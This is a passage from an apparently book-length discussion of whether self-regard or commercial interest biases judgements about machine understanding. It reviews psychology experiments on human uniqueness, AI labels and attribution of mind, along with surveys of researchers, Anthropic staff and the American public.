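If self-regard motivates a judge to deny that machines understand, the judge's denials are weak evidence, but a judgement that a machine does understand is almost as strong evidence as a careful judge's. Hofstadter's admission that machines were undermining beliefs he held dear therefore deserves weight. A company that wants its product to seem clever has the opposite bias, so its claims that the product understands are weak evidence, while its admission that the product doesn't understand something is strong evidence.

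Adding motivated judges helps only if their mistakes are independent. Ten independent denials from such judges would raise the probability that the machine does not understand to about 95%, the same as two from careful judges. But if all ten dislike the conclusion for the same reason, they will tend to be wrong about the same machines, and ten denials may be hardly stronger evidence than one.

Nobody can supply the real percentages, because that would require a set of machines whose understanding was already beyond dispute. But the example shows that a bias reduces how much we learn from the mere fact that someone has reached a verdict. This matters to anyone who has to rely on experts, such as a patient deciding whether to trust a chatbot because a professor said it understood medicine.

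If a judge gives a reason that other people can check, they don't have to rely on the judge. The researchers who removed the clue words from BERT's test may have hoped that BERT would fail, but anyone with the model and the altered test could confirm that its score fell. People likewise have to assess an argument by its premises and the steps between them.

Bias can still affect which reasons people hear about. If a model passes 90% of the possible tests, a sceptic who runs 50 will find about five failures. Publishing only those five would mislead readers, even though each failure was real. An enthusiast could do the same by publishing only the 45 successes. Readers can guard against this by asking how many tests the person ran and how they chose them, without knowing anything about the person's motives.

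Some arguments also rest on a premise that others can't check in this way. Searle says that nobody would understand Chinese in a system of water pipes that copied a Chinese speaker's brain. He expects readers to agree, but those who do are relying on the same kind of intuition, so the argument again depends on testimony, both his and theirs. If people's intuitions lean towards reserving understanding for humans, the premise becomes less credible, even if the rest of the argument follows from it.

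## Experiments on the people who judge

To test parts of Turing's idea that vanity makes people reluctant to credit machines with thought, psychologists randomly assign people to read, watch or judge different things. They randomise because people who doubt that machines understand also differ from other people in many ways, such as how often they use AI. If chance decides who reads about an advance in AI, a sizeable difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the reading.

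Good evidence can change people's judgements, so an experiment that changes them points to bias only if the researchers varied something that should have made no difference to the answer.

### What makes someone human

After AlphaGo's victories at Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the program often turned to what it couldn't do. Social identity theory offers an explanation. It holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. When another group becomes too similar, they feel distinctiveness threat, the sense that their group is becoming less distinct, and they may redefine what sets it apart.

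*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how Santoro and Monin tested this. They listed 20 human attributes, ten of which AI also has to some extent, such as using language, using logic and recognising faces. The other ten, such as being moral, having a sense of humour and feeling love, seemed to belong only to people. About 800 participants read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. So did people who were merely told that AI was improving. The five studies had 5,111 participants in all.

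Participants who had read about AI rated logic and language as no less essential to being human than other participants did, although Santoro and Monin had also expected people to play down what humans share with AI.

The other ratings could have risen without anyone feeling threatened. Someone who has just seen a horse will probably mention stripes when asked to describe a zebra, because a comparison draws attention to differences. An article about AI may bring love and humour to mind in the same way. Santoro and Monin examined two other explanations, that people were treating a non-human thing as human and that they were guessing what the researchers wanted, but a comparison could raise the ratings without either. The results may also be out of date. Writing for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months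 before ChatGPT made LLMs widely known, and ask whether regular users still feel threatened by AI's advances.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports a later set of experiments, with 920 Chinese participants, that produced a different pattern. It uses a distinction psychologists often draw between two sides of having a mind, agency (the capacity to think, plan and communicate) and experience (the capacity to feel). In one experiment, 80 people read that robots, a category that included ChatGPT, had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 more read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, such as planning and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

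The average rating was 4.65 among people who had read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about limited robots. The two reading groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread), which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. A repeat with 350 people again found lower ratings for agency, by about half a standard deviation, and no change in ratings for experience.

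Santoro and Monin found that feelings and character gained importance while reasoning stayed the same, whereas the Chinese experiments found that reasoning lost importance while feelings stayed the same. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* offers two explanations. Santoro and Monin's shared attributes included abilities that people have long associated with machines, such as doing computations and detecting sounds, so the ratings of these attributes may already have been too low to fall much. And the Chinese participants all read about robots of some kind, which may have raised the importance of feelings in both groups.

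The rating scales may explain more of the disagreement than either of these. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an ability is to being human. On the Chinese scale, participants rated whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans and communicates well has good reason to think these abilities are essential to that kind of robot. Their rating on the Chinese scale will then fall even if they think as highly of human planning as before.

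In both sets of results, feelings gained importance relative to reasoning after people read about capable AI. This shift lets people keep seeing humans as distinctive without denying anything about the machine. A person can accept that a chatbot reasons well and decide that reasoning was never what made people special, much as Hofstadter accepted that Deep Blue played chess and withdrew the claim that chess requires thought. If many people respond this way, a threat to human status might even make it easier for them to admit that machines understand things, because their sense of being special would depend less on the answer.

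### How threatened people were

The Chinese researchers also tried to show that threat caused the change. In the experiment with 350 people, they asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines". Those who had read about capable robots averaged 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.09 for the others. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for part of the fall in agency's importance, but the estimate was imprecise. The estimated effect was −0.082, with a plausible range from −0.179 to almost zero (−0.008).

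People could agree with those statements without feeling distress, since an engineer might think the boundary is blurring and be delighted. The scale therefore measures a belief about robots and may not measure a motive.

The final experiment, with 330 people, varied threat directly. Everyone read about advances in robots' abilities. Half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish that they have agency like ours, and the other half read that it was not, because the mechanisms behind it are fundamentally different. People who read that the behaviour was enough rated agency as less important to humans than the other half did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

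These two texts are close to the opposing positions of Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode on what a good test score shows. The experiment therefore changed both what people believed about machines and how threatened they felt, and it can't separate the two effects. Anyone persuaded that robots really plan and think would have reason to see these abilities as less distinctively human, whether or not they wanted to be special.

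Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about agency and experience before and after showing them an LLM's responses. Afterwards, participants rated their own agency and experience more highly but thought these capacities less uniquely human. The higher self-ratings look like self-regard. The other change looks like an admission that machines have some of these capacities, whereas someone defending human uniqueness should have rated them as more uniquely human. People may answer the same questions differently the second time, so a before-and-after comparison is stronger if another group reads something unrelated in between.

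### The same work under two names

Researchers can test for bias more directly by keeping the work the same and changing who gets the credit. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, reported in *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues conclude that people protect a shaken belief in human uniqueness by rating AI art lower.

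People can have less defensive reasons to care who made a picture. They value an original above a perfect copy, partly because of what the artist did. Millet and colleagues also measured, rather than assigned, the belief that only humans are creative. Some people might hold that belief because they think creativity requires intentions that AI lacks. It would be consistent for them to call the AI version less creative, whether or not their view is right.

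*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that the penalty for AI persisted even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. The size of the penalty depends on how researchers measure it. Jacobs (2025), in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that people preferred human-made art more strongly when they had to choose between works than when they rated them on a numerical scale. Choosing between two labelled pictures invites people to decide which maker they favour, so it may exaggerate the bias that would affect someone looking at one picture.

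Two groups have run similar experiments on supportive messages. These come closer to testing understanding because participants are asked whether they feel understood. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who the reader believed wrote it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants and found that people rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

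The label clearly affected how people experienced the same words, but it is less clear that it misled them. To feel heard, a person may want somebody to have listened, so it is relevant to learn that nobody did. Rubin and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which give a reader the most reason to ask whether the author feels anything. Judges who apply a phenomenological requirement, and so think that understanding grief takes relevant experience, would respond this way. The result would be harder to defend as a response to evidence if the label had the same effect on an explanation of how a bicycle works.

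### Irony or misunderstanding

If you tell a friend that you ate fried chicken all day and she replies "You eat so healthily!", you assume she is joking. But if a chatbot gives the same reply, you might suspect it didn't understand you. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, used exchanges like this one, in Chinese, to test how much a speaker's supposed identity affects the way people interpret irony. They told 30 people that the replies came from humans and 29 that they came from a person's AI companion. The researchers had prepared all the dialogues in advance, and the replies were the same for both groups.

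Each participant read 40 exchanges with an ironic reply, then went through them again and chose an explanation, such as irony, politeness or a misunderstanding, whenever a reply's literal meaning didn't fit the conversation. Participants who believed the speaker was human chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times. Those who believed it was an AI chose irony 634 times and misunderstanding 455 times. Labelling the speaker an AI therefore reduced the ratio of irony to misunderstanding from nearly 5 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1.

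Of these studies, this one has the measure closest to the question of machine understanding, because a participant who chose "misunderstanding" was saying that the speaker had failed to grasp a simple statement. Participants chose it about two and a half times as often when the same words came from the AI. Even so, they explained most of the AI's odd replies as irony, so they did not treat it as a machine that could only make mistakes.

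Whether the extra verdicts were unfair depends on how often AI companions misunderstand such remarks. It would be extraordinary for a person to fail to see that fried chicken is unhealthy. Rao and colleagues told participants that the AI was built in their own laboratory, so that they would not judge it by a commercial model's reputation. A reader might sensibly expect more errors from an unknown laboratory system than from an adult human. Similarly, Maudlin argues that a shopper who knows about imitation fruit should look more carefully. Nobody can check which readings were correct, because the researchers prepared every reply.

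Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps. Ironic replies produced a larger positive signal than literal ones between 450 and 900 milliseconds after the crucial word. Researchers often interpret this larger signal as the effort of working out what a speaker really meant. The difference was 0.62 microvolts for a human speaker and 0.35 for the AI. Rao and colleagues take the smaller difference as a sign that people put less effort into looking for an intention behind the AI's words.

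But among people who believed in the AI speaker, the difference was smaller still for those who rated AI as more sincere and trustworthy. The researchers say this is because a favourable opinion made the irony easier to understand. So they interpret a weaker signal as reluctance to see an intention in one comparison and as ease in seeing it in another. Both interpretations could be right, but the signal alone can't distinguish them, so the participants' own choices are better evidence.

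### A study of arguments that did not test labels

Arguments are useful for testing bias because their logic is the same whoever wrote them. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 students to rate the reasoning in two short texts about why Chinese children lack critical thinking, one written by a student and the other by Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The texts were unlabelled, but around nine in ten students correctly guessed which one came from AI.

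On a scale from 1 to 5, students who had just heard a lecture on logical argument rated the AI text 3.46 and the human text 3.78 on average. Students who had not heard the lecture rated the AI text 3.56 and the human text 4.20. The researchers found that people emphasised the strengths of the text they preferred and overlooked its weaknesses. One student wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." In a follow-up with 233 volunteers, ratings of the two texts were related to how logical the volunteers thought AI writing was.

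Cun and colleagues conclude that people's preconceptions about AI shaped their ratings. Their design doesn't establish this, because the texts differed. They describe the AI text as clearly structured but containing invented evidence, and the human text as vivid but poorly argued. A student could have good reasons to prefer either. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers would have had to give two groups the same text and credit it to a human in only one group.

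Participants in the first study also gave their opinion of AI writing after rating the texts, so their impression of the AI text could have shaped that opinion. In the follow-up's printed averages, people who rated the AI text above the human one had a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 on a six-point scale) than people who rated it below (3.76). Either the labels are swapped or the result contradicts the researchers' conclusion.

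### What raises and lowers the attribution of mind

People judge a machine by what it does as well as by what it is. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four studies in which 719 people in the UK read short descriptions of a human or a machine that varied in how sensitive it was to cues in its surroundings. Participants attributed more awareness to both humans and machines when their behaviour was more sensitive to these cues. This suggests that people ordinarily use something like an ability-based standard.

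However, when participants had to rate awareness and consciousness together, they rated the machine at the highest level of sensitivity as less aware than a human who behaved in the same way. Only the questions had changed, since the description of the machine was the same. One explanation is that people defend a boundary between humans and machines when someone mentions consciousness. Another is that "aware" has more than one meaning. Next to a question about consciousness, it may seem to refer to conscious awareness, which is harder to attribute to a machine than a capacity to notice things. "Understands" also has several meanings, so a questionnaire that puts it beside "is conscious" may get fewer positive answers about machines than one that asks whether they can explain and apply an idea.

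How others describe an LLM can also affect how people judge it. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 American adults without special knowledge of computing. (This Chen is not one of the philosophers who contrasted Dr Benchmark with Dr Decode.) Some watched no video. The rest watched a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, explaining how they generate text; as tools, explaining what they are good for; or as companions with intentions of their own. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

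The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings of emotional ones rose from 1.62 to 2.15. Ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, hardly changed. The effect remained after the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers must have drawn conclusions beyond what they had heard.

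The other videos had no detectable effect on these ratings. Turing suggested that people lose respect for a machine's ability when they learn how it works. The machine video explained how LLMs work, but its viewers credited LLMs with about as much mind as people who had watched no video. These viewers may already have assumed that LLMs work mechanically, or five minutes may have been too short to lower their opinion.

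People who credited LLMs with more mental capacities did not trust them more. Viewers of the companion video rated their trust in LLMs' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 among viewers of the tool video, perhaps because a companion seems less dependable than a tool.

Nine months later, Chen, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the companion effect again. They also had everyone answer eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, its viewers agreed with Theta 57% of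 the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

Using Theta also affected opinions. Among viewers of the companion video, people who had used Theta before rating LLMs gave them an average of 5.41 for cognitive capacities, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet used it. Viewers of the tool video showed a similar drop. Theta was so unreliable that people who pay attention to evidence should be expected to lower their ratings after using it. Contact with a more impressive system may have the opposite effect. An article in Psychology Today on a 2026 study by Jacobs's group suggests that familiarity may make chatbots seem less like tools and more like social actors.

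The wording of news reports may affect people's judgements less than a video claiming that LLMs have intentions and could be friends. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described LLMs in either human or computational terms, and found no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to LLMs. The stories may have been too brief, or the companion video may have influenced people through its claims rather than through human-sounding words. In the second case, removing words such as "understands" from news reports would do little to prevent anthropomorphism.

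Stone's participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants and animals but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything else on the list except robots. People who strongly wanted to reserve thought for humans would be unlikely to rate a program above a baby. The participants may have reserved the top place for adults, or they may have compared what babies and chatbots can do.

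### Seeing less in other people

Crediting a machine with a mind might also change how people see one another. Capraro predicted that people who talk to LLMs would come to think that humans work like LLMs. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) provides evidence for a related effect, although in its experiments the effect comes from machines that seem to have feelings.

Kim and McGill base their explanation on how people make comparisons. If you compare your fitness with that of someone moderately athletic, you tend to see the two of you as alike and so think of yourself as more athletic. If you compare it with Michael Jordan's, you think of yourself as less athletic. Psychologists call these effects assimilation and contrast. Kim and McGill reasoned that a machine with a somewhat humanlike mind would seem to belong with people. Because people still credit such a machine with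 less mind than a human, grouping the two should lower their opinion of humans.

In the opening experiment, 195 people watched the robot Atlas either dance or run an obstacle course. Those who watched it dance rated it as having more of a mind (3.29 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale). They were then a little more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in capsules (3.04 against 2.64, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations).

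In another experiment, 280 people read an article that described AI as either very good or limited at emotional understanding. They then placed a typical AI and a typical person on a scale from 0 (an object without intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who read about emotionally capable AI put the AI at 41 and the person at 78, compared with 27 and 83 in the other group. The researchers then described harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and offered everyone a chance to win a gift card from either Amazon or Costco. Among those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

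Defensive pride doesn't explain these results well. Someone protecting human status should think more highly of people after meeting a humanlike machine. In an experiment with the robot videos, Kim and McGill also asked participants how threatened they felt, and accounting for their answers did not change the result.

The effect reversed in that experiment when the robot seemed less like a person. Some of the 451 participants read that Atlas could also see X-rays and infrared. Watching it dance made them see more humanity in others, while it made participants who hadn't read about these abilities see less. Abilities that no human has seem to mark the boundary between people and machines.

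The most useful experiment for judgements about understanding had 651 participants, who read about a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions, a medical program that makes complicated diagnoses, or a program that only summarises questionnaires. Only the therapy program led people to see less humanity in others. The medical program led people to credit AI with more capacity for thought, but they viewed humans about the same way as those who read about the questionnaire program. The experiment therefore found no sign that crediting a machine with an understanding of medicine lowers people's view of humans.

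The effects were small, between about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and most came from a single session. They concern people's views of humans in general and of unfamiliar workers, not of friends and colleagues. But they support a modest version of Guest and Bender's worry, at least for chatbots that companies market as empathetic friends.

### Testing the motive itself

None of these experiments varied the threat to people's status and then measured how much they thought a machine understood. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* varied this threat but asked participants what matters in humans. The irony experiment asked participants whether a speaker had misunderstood, but it varied only who the speaker was.

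Labelling a work as AI-made may make people feel somewhat threatened. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study in which a factual text credited to ChatGPT made people see the chatbot as more of a threat to various aspects of human life. But a label also gives readers information about the author, so a lower opinion of the work could come from the threat or from that information.

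A better experiment would change how much participants wanted a particular answer while giving them the same evidence about the machine. For example, researchers could give everyone a short reasoning test and then tell a random half that they had scored well below an AI system, and the other half that they had scored slightly above it. All the participants would next read the same transcripts, in which a different AI system explains a concept and applies it to new cases, and judge whether it understands the concept. Learning that one AI did well is, if anything, a reason to expect more of another. If people who had lost to the machine were less willing to credit the next one with understanding, evidence could hardly explain it. (The researchers would have to reveal afterwards that the scores were invented.)

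Some participants should judge the same transcripts believing that a human produced them. If losing to a machine also made people judge human strangers more harshly, the loss would have soured their mood generally, and the result would be weak evidence of a wish to defend humanity.

The transcripts should also include real failures, in which a system defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, because a person who doubts every transcript may only be cautious. If losing to a machine made judges like the careful one in the invented example respond like the motivated one, denials of understanding would rise by 50 percentage points for the successes but only 5 for the failures. This measure assumes an ability-based account of understanding, since the researchers would classify transcripts by what the system could do.

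The researchers could test whether people adjust their standard by asking half the participants before they read any transcripts, and half afterwards, what a machine would have to do to show that it understands. If defeat made people more demanding only when they set the standard afterwards, they would have adjusted it to a result they disliked. If defeat made people more demanding in both halves, that would suggest it had changed how they think about understanding in general.

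This design needs far more participants than the irony experiment, which had 59. Suppose that defeat shifted the standard by 0.24 standard deviations, the effect size in the Chinese experiment that varied threat, and only among those who set the standard afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two halves, the researchers would need about 545 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 2,200 in total, before adding the human comparison.

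The same method could test for the opposite bias. Some participants could spend ten minutes coaching the model before judging it, or receive a bonus if other people decided that it understood. This would put them, on a small scale, in the position of a company judging its own product. If they then credited the model with understanding in transcripts where it had plainly failed, that would be evidence of the bias.

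## Surveys of experts and the public

An experiment can show that a label or a video changes people's judgements, but researchers need surveys to find out how common those judgements are. The results depend on whom they ask and on the exact wording of the questions.

### What researchers say

A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some nontrivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of the 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed.

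The statement looks easy to accept because it requires only that one possible model, with unlimited data and computing power, could understand in some serious sense of the word. Taken strictly, disagreeing meant claiming that no amount of text could be enough, which is roughly Bender and Koller's position. Some of the people who disagreed may instead have been thinking of the models they knew. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

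No one appears to have put the same statement to researchers recently. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It surveyed 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience, and 29% regarded current language systems as intelligent. This doesn't mean that researchers had become more sceptical since 2022, because the earlier statement was about what some future model could do, while the later question was about existing systems and used a different word. A researcher could consistently agree with the first and answer no to the second. The later survey also came before AI's mathematical results of 2026.

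Højer and colleagues also found that researchers agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence. All three are abilities, so many of those who declined to call AI systems intelligent may have thought that the systems of the time generalised or reasoned too poorly. If so, better systems could change their minds.

About 49 respondents (16.2%) saw developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research, and they were more likely than the others to think that current systems are intelligent. This may be because they are proud of what their field has made, or they may have chosen the goal because they already thought it was within reach.

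### The same question for a company's staff and the public

An AI company's employees have a clearer interest in the answer. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, compares the company's staff with the American public. In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff.

The researchers listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that.

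| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| It will be able to by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will never be able to do the task (range across tasks) | 19–40% | At most 2% |

The public figures leave out people who chose "don't know", as the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains. These people made up 12% to 21% of respondents, depending on the question. Counting them lowers the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to about 31–34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip questions. The public sample came from an opt-in online panel, so it misses adults who don't use the internet.

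Staff and the public agreed about today's AI but disagreed about its future. A high opinion of their own product doesn't by itself explain this, because it should also have raised the staff's ratings of today's AI. But bias could still have affected their forecasts. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that the value of AI companies depends largely on expectations of what their models will do later. Forecasts are also harder to check than claims about today's models, which leaves more room for wishful thinking.

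Greater exposure to AI might also explain the gap. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* mentions that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release, while more American workers do manual or service jobs. TecnoAndroid objects that if better access explained the gap, it should affect judgements of the present too. One answer is that staff see each model replace the last, so their advantage over the public may be in knowing how fast models improve.

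The public's answers give some support to the idea that exposure to AI raises expectations of it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. When people estimated how much of their own work AI could do by 2030, the figure was 28% on average for all US workers, 40% for regular users in computing, engineering and science, and 75% for Anthropic's staff. Regular use therefore goes with higher expectations, but something else separates Anthropic's staff from other regular users. It could be early access, financial interest, or the fact that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company.

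It will soon be clear which group's forecasts for 2027 were closer. If the staff are right, that will be some evidence that they had learned something the public hadn't, though people with a stake in a forecast can also be right.

Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, and 44% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The survey began nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. With thousands of people in each sample, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, and the timing suggests that the news played a part. But the surveys can't establish this, because everyone was exposed to the same news.

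People can also rate AI highly without welcoming it. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. About three-quarters rated AI at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even for the tasks they thought it did best, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. In the same survey, 64% worried about AI taking people's jobs, and this worry increased with education. Turing expected intellectual people to be the most attached to human superiority, but fear for one's livelihood is a different motive. This fear can even depend on believing that the machine is capable, as with the young mathematicians surveyed that autumn.

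### Scales of human uniqueness

The people who said that AI would never manage a task made a stronger claim than those who said it wouldn't by 2030. *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire made up of claims of this stronger kind. Respondents rate their agreement, from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree), that a robot, "even if ultrasophisticated", will never feel the same emotions as a human, use language in the same way, have consciousness or have morality. Another item is that a robot will always be a mechanical imitation of a human being.

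Giger and colleagues tested the scale in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants, many of them students. They recruited largely by asking people to pass the survey on to friends. Average scores were between about 5 and 5.5. Participants were most divided on the statement about language, which is closest to the question of understanding. In the largest study, with 330 people, its average was 4.26, barely above the midpoint of 4, compared with 5.33 for the statement about emotions.

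The researchers then correlated the scores with other measures. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures don't rise or fall together. High scorers tended to have less favourable attitudes towards robots with human traits (−0.50) and less interest in science fiction (−0.26), and to be slightly more religious (0.18).

In another study, 100 people filled in the scale, watched a video of a robot and rated its warmth and competence. People who scored higher saw the robot as less warm (a correlation of −0.34). The correlation with competence was −0.19, which was not statistically significant, although the paper's discussion lists lower competence among its findings. With only 100 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.37 to zero, so it is unclear whether people who believe more strongly that humans are unique see robots as less competent. Competence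 matters more than warmth for an ability-based account of understanding.

Giger and colleagues hoped that the scale would identify who is most biased. But its statements measure a belief that people can hold for reasons other than bias. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living cells would score high without any wish to feel superior. Agreeing with any of the statements raises the score, so a person who tends to agree with questionnaire statements would also score high.

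One of the correlations suggests a cause other than vanity. People who said they often try to see things from others' point of view scored higher on the scale (0.31). Giger and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that people imagine another mind by starting from their own, which works with other humans but helps little in imagining what it is like to be a robot.

In *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward measured belief in human uniqueness as the difference between ratings of humans and ratings of AI. In October and November 2024, they asked 487 people aged 13 to 19 to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which a human "can plan and do things on purpose", and then to rate AI in the same way. The average was 8.41 for humans and 4.63 for AI, a difference of 3.78. For the capacity to feel emotions and sensations,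 the difference was 5.98.

Participants who used AI more saw a smaller difference between humans and AI. For each step up a five-point scale of use, they rated AI's ability to plan 0.70 points higher, while their ratings of humans hardly changed. Older adolescents also saw a smaller difference than younger ones, but because they rated humans lower and AI about the same. Subtracting one rating from the other gives both groups a weaker "sense of human uniqueness", even though only the heavier users rated AI more highly.

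Pan and colleagues also defined AI use broadly. They included unlocking a phone with one's face or fingerprint, which gives the user no evidence about whether a machine can plan.

People believe human minds are unique even when the comparison is with animals rather than machines. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, questioned 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 communities. They asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings, and whether those thoughts and feelings are like ours. Participants generally said that animals think and feel, but in every society they denied that animals' thoughts are humanlike. Children held this view from an early age. Cultures varied more on whether animals' feelings are humanlike.

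The result could reflect a deep wish to be special, but people may also have noticed real differences, such as that animals don't discuss plans for next year. Someone can think that a crow's thoughts differ from ours without underrating the crow. Separating the two questions is also useful for machines. A person might say that an LLM understands contracts but not as a lawyer does, and a survey with a single yes-or-no question could only record that view as a yes or a no.

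### Which way the influence runs

Pan and colleagues note that they can't tell from their data whether using AI changes adolescents' views or whether adolescents who already credit AI with a mind use it more. The same problem applies to the American users who expected more of AI. People with higher expectations may be more likely to use it, which could produce a difference even if using AI changed no one's views.

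Suppose that 420 of 1,000 workers already expect AI to be able to do nearly everything on the list by 2030. If 280 of them and 220 of the other 580 start using AI at work, 56% of the 500 users will have high expectations, compared with 28% of the 500 non-users. These percentages match the real survey, although nobody in the example changed their mind. The optimists only had to be about 1.8 times as likely as the others to start using AI.

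Two things can also be correlated because a third factor affects both, even if neither affects the other. For example, a religious upbringing might make someone both less interested in science fiction and more inclined to think that only humans have souls. In that case, giving the person science fiction novels might not change the belief.

A statistical model can fit the data well without showing which way the causation runs. Pan and colleagues also measured people's tendency to see minds in things, with questions such as how far the wind has intentions. In their model, which fitted the data very well, using AI strengthens this tendency, and the tendency then weakens the sense of human uniqueness. But a model in which the tendency draws people to AI and also weakens their sense of human uniqueness would fit exactly as well, because it predicts the same correlations.

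Pan and colleagues suggest following adolescents over time or randomly assigning them to use AI more or less. The companion video experiment, which randomly assigned adults, suggests that exposure can influence belief, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation among adolescents this effect explains.

### What a "yes" measures

Like Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, people who agree about a machine's results can still answer a survey differently, because their answers depend on how they define understanding as well as what they think of the machine. Suppose 100 researchers all think that a particular LLM answers questions well in new situations and has no conscious experience. If 51 of them take understanding to be an ability and 49 think it requires experience, their answers will split 51 to 49, as responses did in a 2022 survey.

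A steady percentage can be just as misleading. In an imagined survey of 100 people, 80 use an ability-based standard, and half of them think the model meets it. The other 20 require consciousness and say the model doesn't understand, so 40% say it does. A few years later the model is much better, and everyone who uses the ability-based standard thinks it passes. But only 40 people still use that standard, because the rest now require consciousness. The result is again 40%, even though both the model and people's standards have changed.

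Definitions of understanding may differ even more between experts and the public than within either group. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper about how language researchers talk to journalists, notes that it sounds reasonable to say a person must understand in order to predict, but researchers don't agree that this is true of a language model. Outsiders may hear the field's terms as claims about everyday thinking. If a pollster asked both groups whether an LLM understands English, a gap between their answers might come from how each group defines "understands".

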